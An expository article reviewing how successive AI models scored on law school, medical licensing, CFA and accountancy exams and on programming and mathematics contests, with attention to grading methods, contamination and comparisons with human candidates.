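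Law school exams are a better test of legal writing. In spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and six other University of Maryland professors gave o3 their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). The abstract in The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) lists o3's grades as three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, answers by GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have earned between a B+ and a D.

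The older grades support Martínez's doubts about GPT-4's essays, because the model was graded directly against law students. American law schools usually centre their curves around a B or B+, so GPT-4-turbo's best grade was probably about average and its worst was very poor. o3's worst grade would be about average, and the professors found "clear, fixable explanations" for two of o3's lowest grades.

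Law essays have no answer key, so o3's improvement on them is some evidence against the idea that training on checkable answers helps only where answers are checkable. The skills may carry over, because spotting every issue in a long set of facts and applying the rules one by one is a kind of step-by-step reasoning. o3 may instead have benefited from better pretraining. Eight grades from one school aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

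TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that the Maryland group repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.5. It did not do noticeably better than o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. This may be a real plateau, but the grading scale would make progress hard to see. Three of o3's eight grades were already A+, the highest available, so professors could not have given a higher grade to an even better answer on those exams.

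### Medical licensing exams

The US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps, which future doctors take during medical school and their first years of training. The questions are multiple choice, except for some simulated cases in Step 3. Candidates need to answer roughly 60% of the questions correctly to pass.

Kung and colleagues found that ChatGPT roughly reached the passing threshold in early 2023, and Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 exceeded it by more than 20 points. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both results.

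Many developers used MedQA instead, a benchmark of USMLE-style questions with 1,273 in its English test set. Google's Flan-PaLM, a general language model, scored 67.6% on it in December 2022. Med-PaLM, a version adapted for medicine, scored 67.2%, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% the following May. In November 2024, Microsoft researchers reported 96.0% for o1-preview, which had no special medical training. That is well above the roughly 87% that Hendrycks and colleagues took as the 95th percentile of human candidates when they set MMLU's "expert" figure. However, MedQA's questions come from preparation material and have been public since 2020, so a model may have been trained on some of them. A MedQA score is also not an official USMLE score.

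Results elsewhere were similar. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports results on 937 questions from three German licensing exams, where the pass mark is 60%. GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly and passed all three exams. GPT-3.5 answered 58% correctly and passed one exam, with 61%. A meta-analysis of 45 studies in 17 countries, cited by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, found averages of 81% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-3.5.

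It looks as if GPT-3.5 was much further along in medicine than in law, since it nearly passed in Germany and failed the bar exam by about 50 points. But compare it with the average candidate on multiple-choice questions:

| Multiple-choice questions | Average candidate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam | 68% | 49% | 76% |
| German medical licensing exams | 76% | 58% | 85% |

GPT-3.5 trailed the average candidate by 19 points in law and 18 in medicine, while GPT-4 was ahead by 8 in law and 9 in medicine. The gaps were about the same in both professions, though the human averages are not perfectly comparable because the one for law comes from a practice platform. GPT-3.5 came closer to passing in medicine largely because the pass mark on Germany's medical exam is far below the average student's score, and because only the bar exam required essays.

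### Four Spanish health exams

Researchers have tested several generations of models on the MIR, Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training, which makes it useful for tracking models over time. Candidates compete for places, so their rank matters more than a pass mark. In January 2025, 13,711 people sat the exam for 9,007 positions (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*).

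GPT-3.5 scored about 51% on the MIR, Spain's entrance exam for medical residency. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* (Guillen-Grima et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 86.8% of the 182 questions without pictures on the 2022 exam when tested in Spanish. On the 23 questions with pictures, it did no better than guessing, scoring 26.1% in English and 13.0% in Spanish.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested much newer models on the MIR of January 2026 and on the parallel exams for nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. All four exams use multiple-choice questions with four options and deduct points for wrong answers. The researchers excluded questions that the authorities had annulled or left without an official answer, so 839 remained.

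The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt. Each of these 12 configurations took the exams once. GPT-5.2 at high effort did best, answering 795 of the 839 questions correctly (94.8%). It missed one of the 203 questions on the MIR. The weakest configuration, which used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 85.2% overall.

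Both model families came out in late 2025, so the exact questions were almost certainly not in their training text. The researchers caution that they did not check for similar questions from earlier years, and such exams repeatedly cover the same topics.

The following table covers the 828 questions for which the researchers had results from both the candidates and all 12 configurations. The figures for candidates leave out blank answers.

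| Exam | Questions | Average candidate | Average configuration | Correlation in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |

The models scored far above the average candidate in every profession. Their highest and lowest scores were in the same professions as the candidates', so the order of the professions may reflect the difficulty of each exam much more than what the models know.

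The study also reports how often teachers agreed with the official answers, which serves as a rough expert baseline. Agreement was 97.0% in medicine, 93.7% in pharmacy, 93.2% in nursing and 88.1% in psychology. GPT-5.2 at high effort beat the teachers in every field except nursing, where it scored 90.5% on the full exam. García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, since a teacher who disagrees with the official answer may have a good reason.

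The last column of the table compares how hard the questions were for people and for models. The researchers calculated the share of candidates and the share of configurations that answered each question correctly, then the rank correlation between the two shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same for both. Across all 828 questions, the correlation was 0.40.

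The correlation is low partly because the models got so many questions right. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, so those questions can't be ranked by difficulty for a model. To see whether this explained the low correlation, the researchers simulated models that were uniformly better than people but had the most difficulty with the same questions. The simulation took account of the near-perfect scores and still predicted a correlation of about 0.63. It also predicted that every configuration would correctly answer about 51 questions that fewer than half the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147.

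On questions where a wrong option was the most popular choice, people averaged 24.4% and the model configurations 79.5%, so the models did not simply perform like very strong candidates. The study's data can't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that some questions depend on rare facts, which a candidate may never have learned or may have forgotten by the January exam, while a model can retain a fact from a few mentions in its training text. An MIR score of 99% from a model therefore does not imply the same mix of knowledge and skill as 99% from a doctor. The exams also include no patients, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues draw no conclusions about clinical ability.

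Pictures were still a weakness, but much less so than for GPT-4. On the MIR, where the researchers supplied the images, the configurations correctly answered 89.9% of the questions with pictures and 96.6% of the others. For the nursing and pharmacy exams, the researchers sent only the text. The models still got 71.2% of the questions with missing pictures right, compared with 95.1% of the rest, so they could often work out the answer from the wording alone.

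The 71.2% figure excludes ten nursing questions with missing pictures, because there were no candidate results for them. GPT-5.2 at high effort got at most one of those ten right. Without them, its nursing score rises from 90.5% to between 94% and 95%, so most of its apparent weakness in nursing came from the missing pictures.

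## The three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) Program, a qualification for people who manage investments, has three exams, each in a different format. Because all three test the same profession, they come closer to a controlled comparison than exams in law and medicine, which differ in subject, format and pass mark all at once, making it hard to tell which difference matters. Level I has 180 separate multiple-choice questions with three options each. Level II has 88 multiple-choice questions in sets of four, each based on a case that describes a client or company and often includes tables. Level III also uses cases, but about half of the marks are for written answers.

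The comparison isn't perfect, because Level III also concentrates on managing portfolios. The CFA Institute, which runs the exams, doesn't publish its past papers or pass marks, so researchers use mock exams and estimates of the pass mark, some of which come from candidates comparing their results online. For Level I, those estimates rose from 65% in December 2019 to 71.1% in February 2021. A model that passed a mock exam by these estimates would probably have passed the real exam. Usually 55% to 65% of people pass Level III, so the median test-taker there must score at least the pass mark.

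### Which models passed

ChatGPT failed the first two levels in 2023, with best scores of 63.0% on Level I and 47.6% on Level II. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) set the pass mark for Level I at 70% overall and at least 60% in each of ten topics, and for Level II at 60% overall and at least 50% in each topic.

GPT-4 passed Level I with 73% to 75%, depending on the prompt. On Level II it scored 57.4% when it answered directly and 61.4% when it reasoned step by step first. Callanan and colleagues called the lower score borderline, but it was a fail by their own rule because GPT-4 also scored below 50% in three topics. Reasoning step by step barely helped on Level I, and Callanan and colleagues thought it helped more on Level II because a model has to work out which parts of a long case matter.

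Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models*, added Level III. GPT-4o passed Level I with 88.1% and Level II with 76.7%, but scored 55.0% on Level III, with 63.4% on the multiple-choice half and 46.2% on the written questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on multiple choice (65.8%) but got 6.8% of the written marks. Many of the weaker models recited too much of the case, or reached the right answer without explaining it well enough to earn the marks.

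By July 2025, reasoning models were passing Level III. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models against an estimated pass mark of 63% to 65%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9%.

### All three levels in one study

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, ran old and new models on the same 980 mock questions: 540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III, half of them constructed-response. They kept the 2023 pass rules for the first two levels. For Level III, a model had to average at least 63% over the two formats. These are the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

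| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

GPT-4 averaged 62.0% on Level III, one point short of a pass. GPT-4o passed with 67.8%, and all six reasoning models in the study also passed. The highest scores on the first two levels came from prompts that asked only for the answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I (the paper's abstract mistakenly lists this score under Level II), and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II.

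The order of the passes fits the idea that format matters, but the scores fit it less well. GPT-5's largest drop, from 92.6% to 75.0%, was between two sets of case-based multiple-choice questions. Its score was only another three points lower on the written questions, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did better on the written questions than on the multiple-choice ones.

Patel and colleagues took their Level III questions from AnalystPrep, a commercial preparation company, and the others from the CFA Institute. AnalystPrep's questions might be harder, but that probably doesn't fully explain the lower Level III scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,560 official mock questions, all multiple choice, and o1's score still fell from 94.8% on Level I to 89.3% on Level II and 79.1% on Level III. Level III seems to be harder for models even when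 they don't have to write anything.

Exam level is a poor guide to how difficult an individual question is for models, though. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the CFA exams and the two-part Financial Risk Manager exam. It sorted the questions into three bands by how many models got them right, and found only a modest association between band and exam stage (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). The best model scored 85.3%, which is not comparable with the mock-exam scores because about a quarter of the questions were missing a case or table needed to answer them.

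In Shetty and colleagues' averages, reasoning models beat the other models by about 4 points on Level III multiple choice (73.1% against 69.4%) but by more than 13 on the written questions when a human expert marked them (76.0% against 62.5%). Like o3's improvement on law school essays, this suggests that training on checkable answers may also help with written work. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two groups of models differ in size and age as well as training.

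### From calculation to ethics

Calculation held back the earlier models. Yao and colleagues separated the 374 questions that required a calculation from the 1,186 that did not:

| Model | Calculation | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 81.3% |
| o1 | 92.5% | 90.6% |

The prompt probably made GPT-4o look weaker than it was. It asked for the chosen option first and then an explanation of up to 100 words, so GPT-4o, like GPT-3 on MMLU, had to answer before writing out any steps, which put it at a disadvantage to the reasoning models. This may also partly explain why GPT-4o narrowly failed Level II in this study, with 59.5%. But it scored 71.6% on Level II in Patel and colleagues' tests with no written reasoning, so the choice of questions must matter too.

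By late 2025, all six reasoning models that Patel and colleagues tested answered every Level II question on quantitative methods and economics correctly. Ethics now had the highest error rate. GPT-5 missed 17% of the Level II ethics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each missed 21%, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 46%.

There were only 24 ethics questions, so an error rate of 17% means four mistakes and 21% means five. GPT-4 made six. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the error rate in the other nine topics fell from roughly 30% to 5% or 6%, while the number of ethics mistakes fell by two, which could easily be luck.

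Ethics cases were already hard for models in 2023. GPT-4 answered 80.3% of Level I ethics questions correctly but only 43.8% on Level II, where it scored 66.7% on quantitative methods. Ethics cases stood out more as models improved at calculation. The exams also changed. About 42% of Callanan and colleagues' Level I questions required calculation, compared with 22% of Patel and colleagues', because the 2024 curriculum moved basic calculations into the preparatory reading.

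Ethics is a weakness only for some models and on some levels. GPT-5 missed 5% of the 81 ethics questions on Level I, where GPT-4 had missed 30%. In Yao and colleagues' tests, o3-mini got 58.3% on Level II ethics, its worst topic, but o1 got 88.3%, close to its average. On Level III, all six reasoning models did worst on performance measurement, which includes judging whether a benchmark suits a portfolio. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed eight of the 12 questions on that topic and none of the 12 on ethics.

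One of GPT-5's mistakes illustrates why ethics cases are difficult. An analyst and a supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use and show it to their firm, which doesn't want it. They then sell it to an outside asset manager and tell the firm about the sale. GPT-5 recalled the relevant rules and concluded that both had broken them by not getting written consent first. According to the answer key, neither had, because they had kept the firm informed. The answer depends on how strictly to read a professional code, and no calculation would show that GPT-5 had read it too strictly.

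### Who marked the written answers?

In Patel and colleagues' study, o4-mini marked the written answers, rather than someone with a CFA charter. The researchers gave it the case, the question, a model answer, the marking scheme and the response, and asked it for a whole number of points. They warn that automated graders tend to favour long answers and may overlook subtle errors in logic. A step-by-step prompt, which told the model to include its thinking in the response, raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0%, the highest score, and Grok 4's from 71.2% to 80.2%. Some of that gain may be due to longer answers. GPT-5 scored 71.8% with or without the step-by-step prompt.

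The best check on AI grading comes from Shetty and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader mark the same 989 answers. The two gave identical marks about 70% of the time. The human's marks were on average 5.6 points out of 100 higher, perhaps because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to be strict. The human scored only three of the 23 models lower than GPT-4.1 did, by at most 3.3 points, for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 didn't favour its own answers. It gave itself 54.4 and the human gave it 68.5, the widest gap for any model.

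With only one human grader, there is no way to tell how much two experts would have differed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) presents automated marking more favorably, reporting that small models given the full marking scheme produce the same scores as the most capable ones. That shows consistency, but graders that agree can still all be too strict, and GPT-4.1 also had a marking scheme.

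The newest models' passes still look safe. GPT-5 would have failed Level III only if o4-mini had marked its written answers more than 20 points too high. GPT-4o's pass is less secure, because it would have failed if its written mark were about 10 points too high. With the prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 63.2%, barely above the pass mark.

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written questions in the 2024 study. Patel and colleagues attribute their higher figure of 66.7% to newer mock exams and a later version of the model. Most of the difference probably comes from the exams or the marking, because ChatGPT, a much older model, improved even more between the two studies, from 17.4% to 44.4%. Lenient marking by o4-mini can't be the full explanation, since Shetty and colleagues' human grader gave GPT-4o 64.4%. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o proposed the marks and a human charterholder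 checked them. It seems that GPT-4o was close to the Level III pass mark, and that whether it passed depended on the mock exam.

### Accountancy exams in 2026

There don't seem to be comparable results for actuarial exams, but there is a recent test in accountancy with little risk of contamination. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on six Japanese financial exams held between May and August 2026, after the training cutoffs that developers reported for the leading models.

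Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 97.1% on the multiple-choice first stage of the exam for certified public accountants, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8%. On the exam for tax accountants, which consists of essays and long calculations, they scored 79.4% and 73.7%. The other ten models also did worse on the tax exam, most of them by more than 30 points.

This looks like the CFA pattern, in which models did well on multiple choice before they did well on long written answers. But constructed responses were not difficult in themselves. On an advanced bookkeeping exam where candidates mostly write down amounts they have calculated, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The tax exam also covers different material and supplies only 40 of the 321 questions. Sugiura and colleagues give no scores for human candidates, so the results show which exams are harder for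 models but not whether any model has reached human level.

GPT-5.1 marked the essays by counting how many of the answer key's main points each one covered, and a second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, gave closely matching scores. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure, and calculation errors were rare. Typically, a model could explain the purpose of a legal provision but couldn't list all of its requirements. Access to a terminal and the web raised GPT-6 Astra's average over the six exams from 93.6% to 97.3%, and that of a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, from 57.7% to 87.6%. On the web, the models mostly consulted the government's database of statutes.

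## Programming and mathematics contests

In 2023 GPT-4 could pass the bar exam and the first level of the CFA, but it was very poor at programming contests. A contest problem describes a task and limits the time and memory a program may use. A program solves the problem only if it gives the right output on every hidden test within those limits. For example, the task might be to count the pairs in a list of 200,000 numbers that add up to a given total. A beginner can write a program that tries every pair, but that takes about 20 billion additions, far too many for a limit of a second or two. The contestant has to find a faster method, such as sorting the list first, and program it without a bug.

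GPT-4's success rate on Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, fell sharply as problems got harder. OpenAI reported that it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12 easy problems, 8 medium ones and no hard ones. OpenAI gave no human scores for Leetcode, so the comparison with people has to come from Codeforces.

### The Codeforces rating

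Codeforces gives every contestant a rating that rises and falls with results, much like the Elo rating of a chess player. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes above B in a contest is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

With equal ratings the chance is one half, and with a lead of 400 points it is 10/11, or about 91%.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company rated a model. OpenAI simulated 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, which the model had not seen in training, and worked out where its score would have placed it among the human contestants. It then found the rating that made those placings most likely. The percentiles compare a model's rating with those of the site's active contestants.

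| Model | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 260 | below 5th |
| GPT-4 | 392 | below 5th |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

By the formula, GPT-4o would finish above o1 about once in 146 contests, and o1 would finish above o3 about once in 425.

The ratings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from an older method, which probably understates their ability. In March 2023, OpenAI simulated each of 10 contests 100 times, rated each simulation separately and averaged the ratings. In roughly half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counts as a rating of 0. If that share holds for GPT-4, its other simulations averaged about 780, close to GPT-4o's 808. The change of method may therefore explain some of the apparent progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It can't explain the jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview,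 because OpenAI rated those two models in the same way and published both results on the same day in September 2024.

OpenAI let a model submit ten programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. This helped the models, because human contestants can resubmit but see results only for a smaller set of tests during the contest. Codeforces also rewards speed, and a model can work on every problem at once. To limit that advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

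A rating of 2724 would have put o3 among the world's top 200 active contestants. The very best contestants were still well ahead, with solve rates above 85%.

### AlphaCode and a million attempts

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode became the first system to place near the middle of the field in simulated Codeforces contests. DeepMind built it for programming contests, at a time when the best general models could barely solve a contest problem. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile in 2023. Both systems wrote up to a million programs for each problem, then used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten to submit.

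If a model writes a correct program once in 100,000 tries, ten tries will include a correct one for about one in 10,000 problems, but a million tries will include at least one more than 99.99% of the time. The difficulty is then finding the few correct programs. Running every program on the examples in the problem statement removes most of the wrong ones without a human judge, a method that can't be used to sort essays.

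GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem and no filter like AlphaCode's. Its score, below the 5th percentile, therefore shows how well it did with roughly the number of attempts a person might make. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was a worse programmer than AlphaCode, which had reached the middle of the rankings a year earlier.

### o1-ioi at the 2024 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main international programming contest for school students. Each country sends up to four contestants, who work alone on three problems a day for two days, five hours each day. In 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi under the same limits as the contestants, including a maximum of 50 submissions per problem.

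OpenAI started from o1 and continued its reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an emphasis on the language C++. It then put the model inside a procedure similar to AlphaCode's:

1. The olympiad divides each problem into subtasks, such as a version with small inputs, and credits a contestant with the best result on each. OpenAI prepared a separate copy of the problem for every subtask and removed the information about the others.
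2. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that produced random test inputs, and further programs that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
4. All the candidate programs ran on these inputs. Programs whose outputs matched on every input went into the same cluster, since they would almost certainly earn the same mark and submitting two of them would waste a submission.
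5. Each program got a score from a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the size of these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.
6. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, cycling through the subtasks from the hardest down. When it solved a subtask, it stopped working on it. It also used the solution to narrow the search on broader subtasks that included the solved one, discarding any program that gave different outputs on the inputs they shared.

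o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile of the contestants. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure was worth nearly 60. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all, the score would have been 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal. o1-ioi had therefore written enough correct programs for gold, but the procedure couldn't pick them out in 50 tries.

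On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 (93rd percentile) without the procedure. A filter that rejected programs failing the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214 (98th percentile). The same system ranked in the top 2% on Codeforces but in the middle of the olympiad field. Anyone can join Codeforces, whereas olympiad contestants have usually come through a national selection.

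### What o3 did instead

OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems, which were newer than its training data. The model received each problem whole, rather than split into subtasks, and wrote 1,024 programs for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, without using clusters or tuned penalties. o3 scored 395.64 points, enough for gold.

OpenAI's engineers had built automatic tests into o1-ioi, but o3 learned through reinforcement learning to test programs in its own chain of thought. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second one that solved the problem in the slow, obvious way. It then ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs, as experienced contestants do. In an example that OpenAI published, o3 tested its programs on random strings of one to four letters. The slow program would exceed the contest's time limit,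 but it finishes at once on strings this short. Any difference between the outputs points to a mistake, most likely in the fast program.

OpenAI concluded that this kind of training had removed the need for hand-designed strategies. It did remove the need for elaborate ones, but o3 still depended on writing many programs and choosing among them. For its Codeforces rating, o3 wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them. On one problem, only six programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but the top-ranked program passed.

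The results for individual problems are also uneven. Codeforces rates problems and people on the same scale, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. o3 solved a problem rated 3400, which very few people could do, but failed one rated 2000, for which only one of 1,162 programs was correct. A person with o3's rating would rarely miss the easier problem.

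### Beating the best contestants

In the summer of 2025, *AetherCode*, a benchmark from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, argued that models were still far from the best human programmers. It tested them on 456 problems from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, solved 35.5% of the problems on a first try and 46.6% within four tries. It solved 65.3% of the easy problems but 8.0% of the hard ones. On the 20 problems that no contestant solved, it succeeded in 3.8% of attempts, or about three out of 80. GPT-4o solved 4.9% of the problems from 2024.

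The benchmark's creators had two complaints about earlier benchmarks. The first was that Leetcode problems are fairly easy and often ask for a single function, while Codeforces contests are too short for problems that need long, intricate programs. The second was that many benchmarks have weak hidden tests, so a program with a bug can pass. To make their own tests stronger, they collected more than 30,000 human solutions, right and wrong, and had 67 experienced contestants write tests until every wrong solution failed and every right one passed. Weak tests matter for any claim that programs are easy to check, because the check depends on the tests. They are less of a concern for OpenAI's Codeforces ratings, because the company ran the complete set of tests and confirmed some results on the site's own grading service.

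The argument about the human lead soon looked dated. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the top university contest, teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). This result is compatible with the low benchmark scores because ByteDance and M-A-P tested models that were already public, with each answer capped at 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's contest system was newer and probably used much more computation.

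A system first outscored every contestant at the informatics olympiad in August 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how specialised versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models did this. The researchers gathered 22,000 problems and trained a small model and a large one on worked reasoning, using reinforcement learning only for the small one. They also designed GenCorrect, a search procedure that generates programs, evaluates them and uses the feedback to write better ones.

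On the 2025 olympiad's problems, the extra training raised the small model's score by 161 points, from 130 to 291, and the GenCorrect search raised it by another 177, to 468. Strategies designed by people therefore still helped after o3. For 2026, the researchers adapted the large model to the olympiad and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points. The winner among nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

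| Olympiad | System | Score (of 600) | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi, in the contest | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o3, afterwards | 395.64 | about 360 |
| 2025 | Large Nemotron model, afterwards | 502 | 438.3 |
| 2026 | Large Nemotron model, during the contest | 535.4 | 361.12 |

AI systems went from the middle of the olympiad field to first place in two years. Every system in the table made hundreds or thousands of parallel attempts, which a contestant can't do, and two of the three were specialised for contests. These results don't show how well a general model would do at the olympiad with one attempt per problem, but it would surely score lower.

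### From the AMC to the AIME

School mathematics contests in the United States are held in stages. Students start with the AMC 10, for tenth grade and below, or the harder AMC 12, open up to twelfth grade. Both are multiple choice. The best students go on to the AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the best of those go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs.

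On the entry-level mathematics contests, GPT-4 oddly did better on the harder exam. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, between the 45th and 66th percentiles, and 30 out of 150 on the easier AMC 10, between the 6th and 12th percentiles.

The AMC 10 and AMC 12 each have 25 questions with five options. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing. GPT-4 got ten questions right on the AMC 12 but only five on the AMC 10, the average for random guessing. Its AMC 10 score of 30 was lower than the 37.5 points a blank paper would earn. The five-question gap between the exams is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 without the pictures, the gap shrank to two questions (36 points against 48). GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the AMC 10 than on the AMC 12. The percentiles are also rough, because OpenAI had to use score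 distributions from the previous year. The two scores show that GPT-4 was weak at contest mathematics, but they aren't precise enough to show more than that.

GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams, or 1.8 out of 15, according to the text of OpenAI's announcement of o1 (a table there gives 9.3%). o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74%. These figures are for one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took its most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93%, or 13.9 problems, when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts.

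OpenAI said the score of 13.9 placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. That comparison favors the model, because a student takes the exam only once and the real cutoff also includes the AMC score. The single-attempt average of 11.1 problems is a fairer measure, and is still a very good score among students who have already done well on the AMC.

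A three-time olympiad gold medallist had scored 90% on MATH. GPT-4o scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%. General models overtook strong human contestants in both mathematics and programming with the same release, when only a short answer or a working program counted.

### Right answers and weak proofs

A correct answer earns full marks on the AIME even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested whether reasoning models could write full proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models attempted the problems within hours of the problems' release, and experts marked the proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks. All the other models, including a version of o1 that used extra computation, earned less than 5%.

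Models typically spotted a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, or called the hardest step obvious and skipped it. These habits lose no points on the AIME, and training that rewards only a correct final answer does little to discourage them. The gap between AIME and olympiad results was therefore partly due to format, but the olympiad's problems are also much harder.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points, and every solution is a proof. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, matching the world's best high school students. Both companies' models solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, the minimum for gold, and some contestants scored higher. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

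As in programming, more specialised systems had done well earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but needed up to three days for some problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). No contestant could have scored higher, so the systems at least matched the top performers. For the same reason, the contest can't measure how much better a stronger model would be.

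### Open problems

Research mathematics has no such ceiling. Open problems are unsolved, so they have no answer key or field of candidates, and the only human reference point is what mathematicians have solved so far.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

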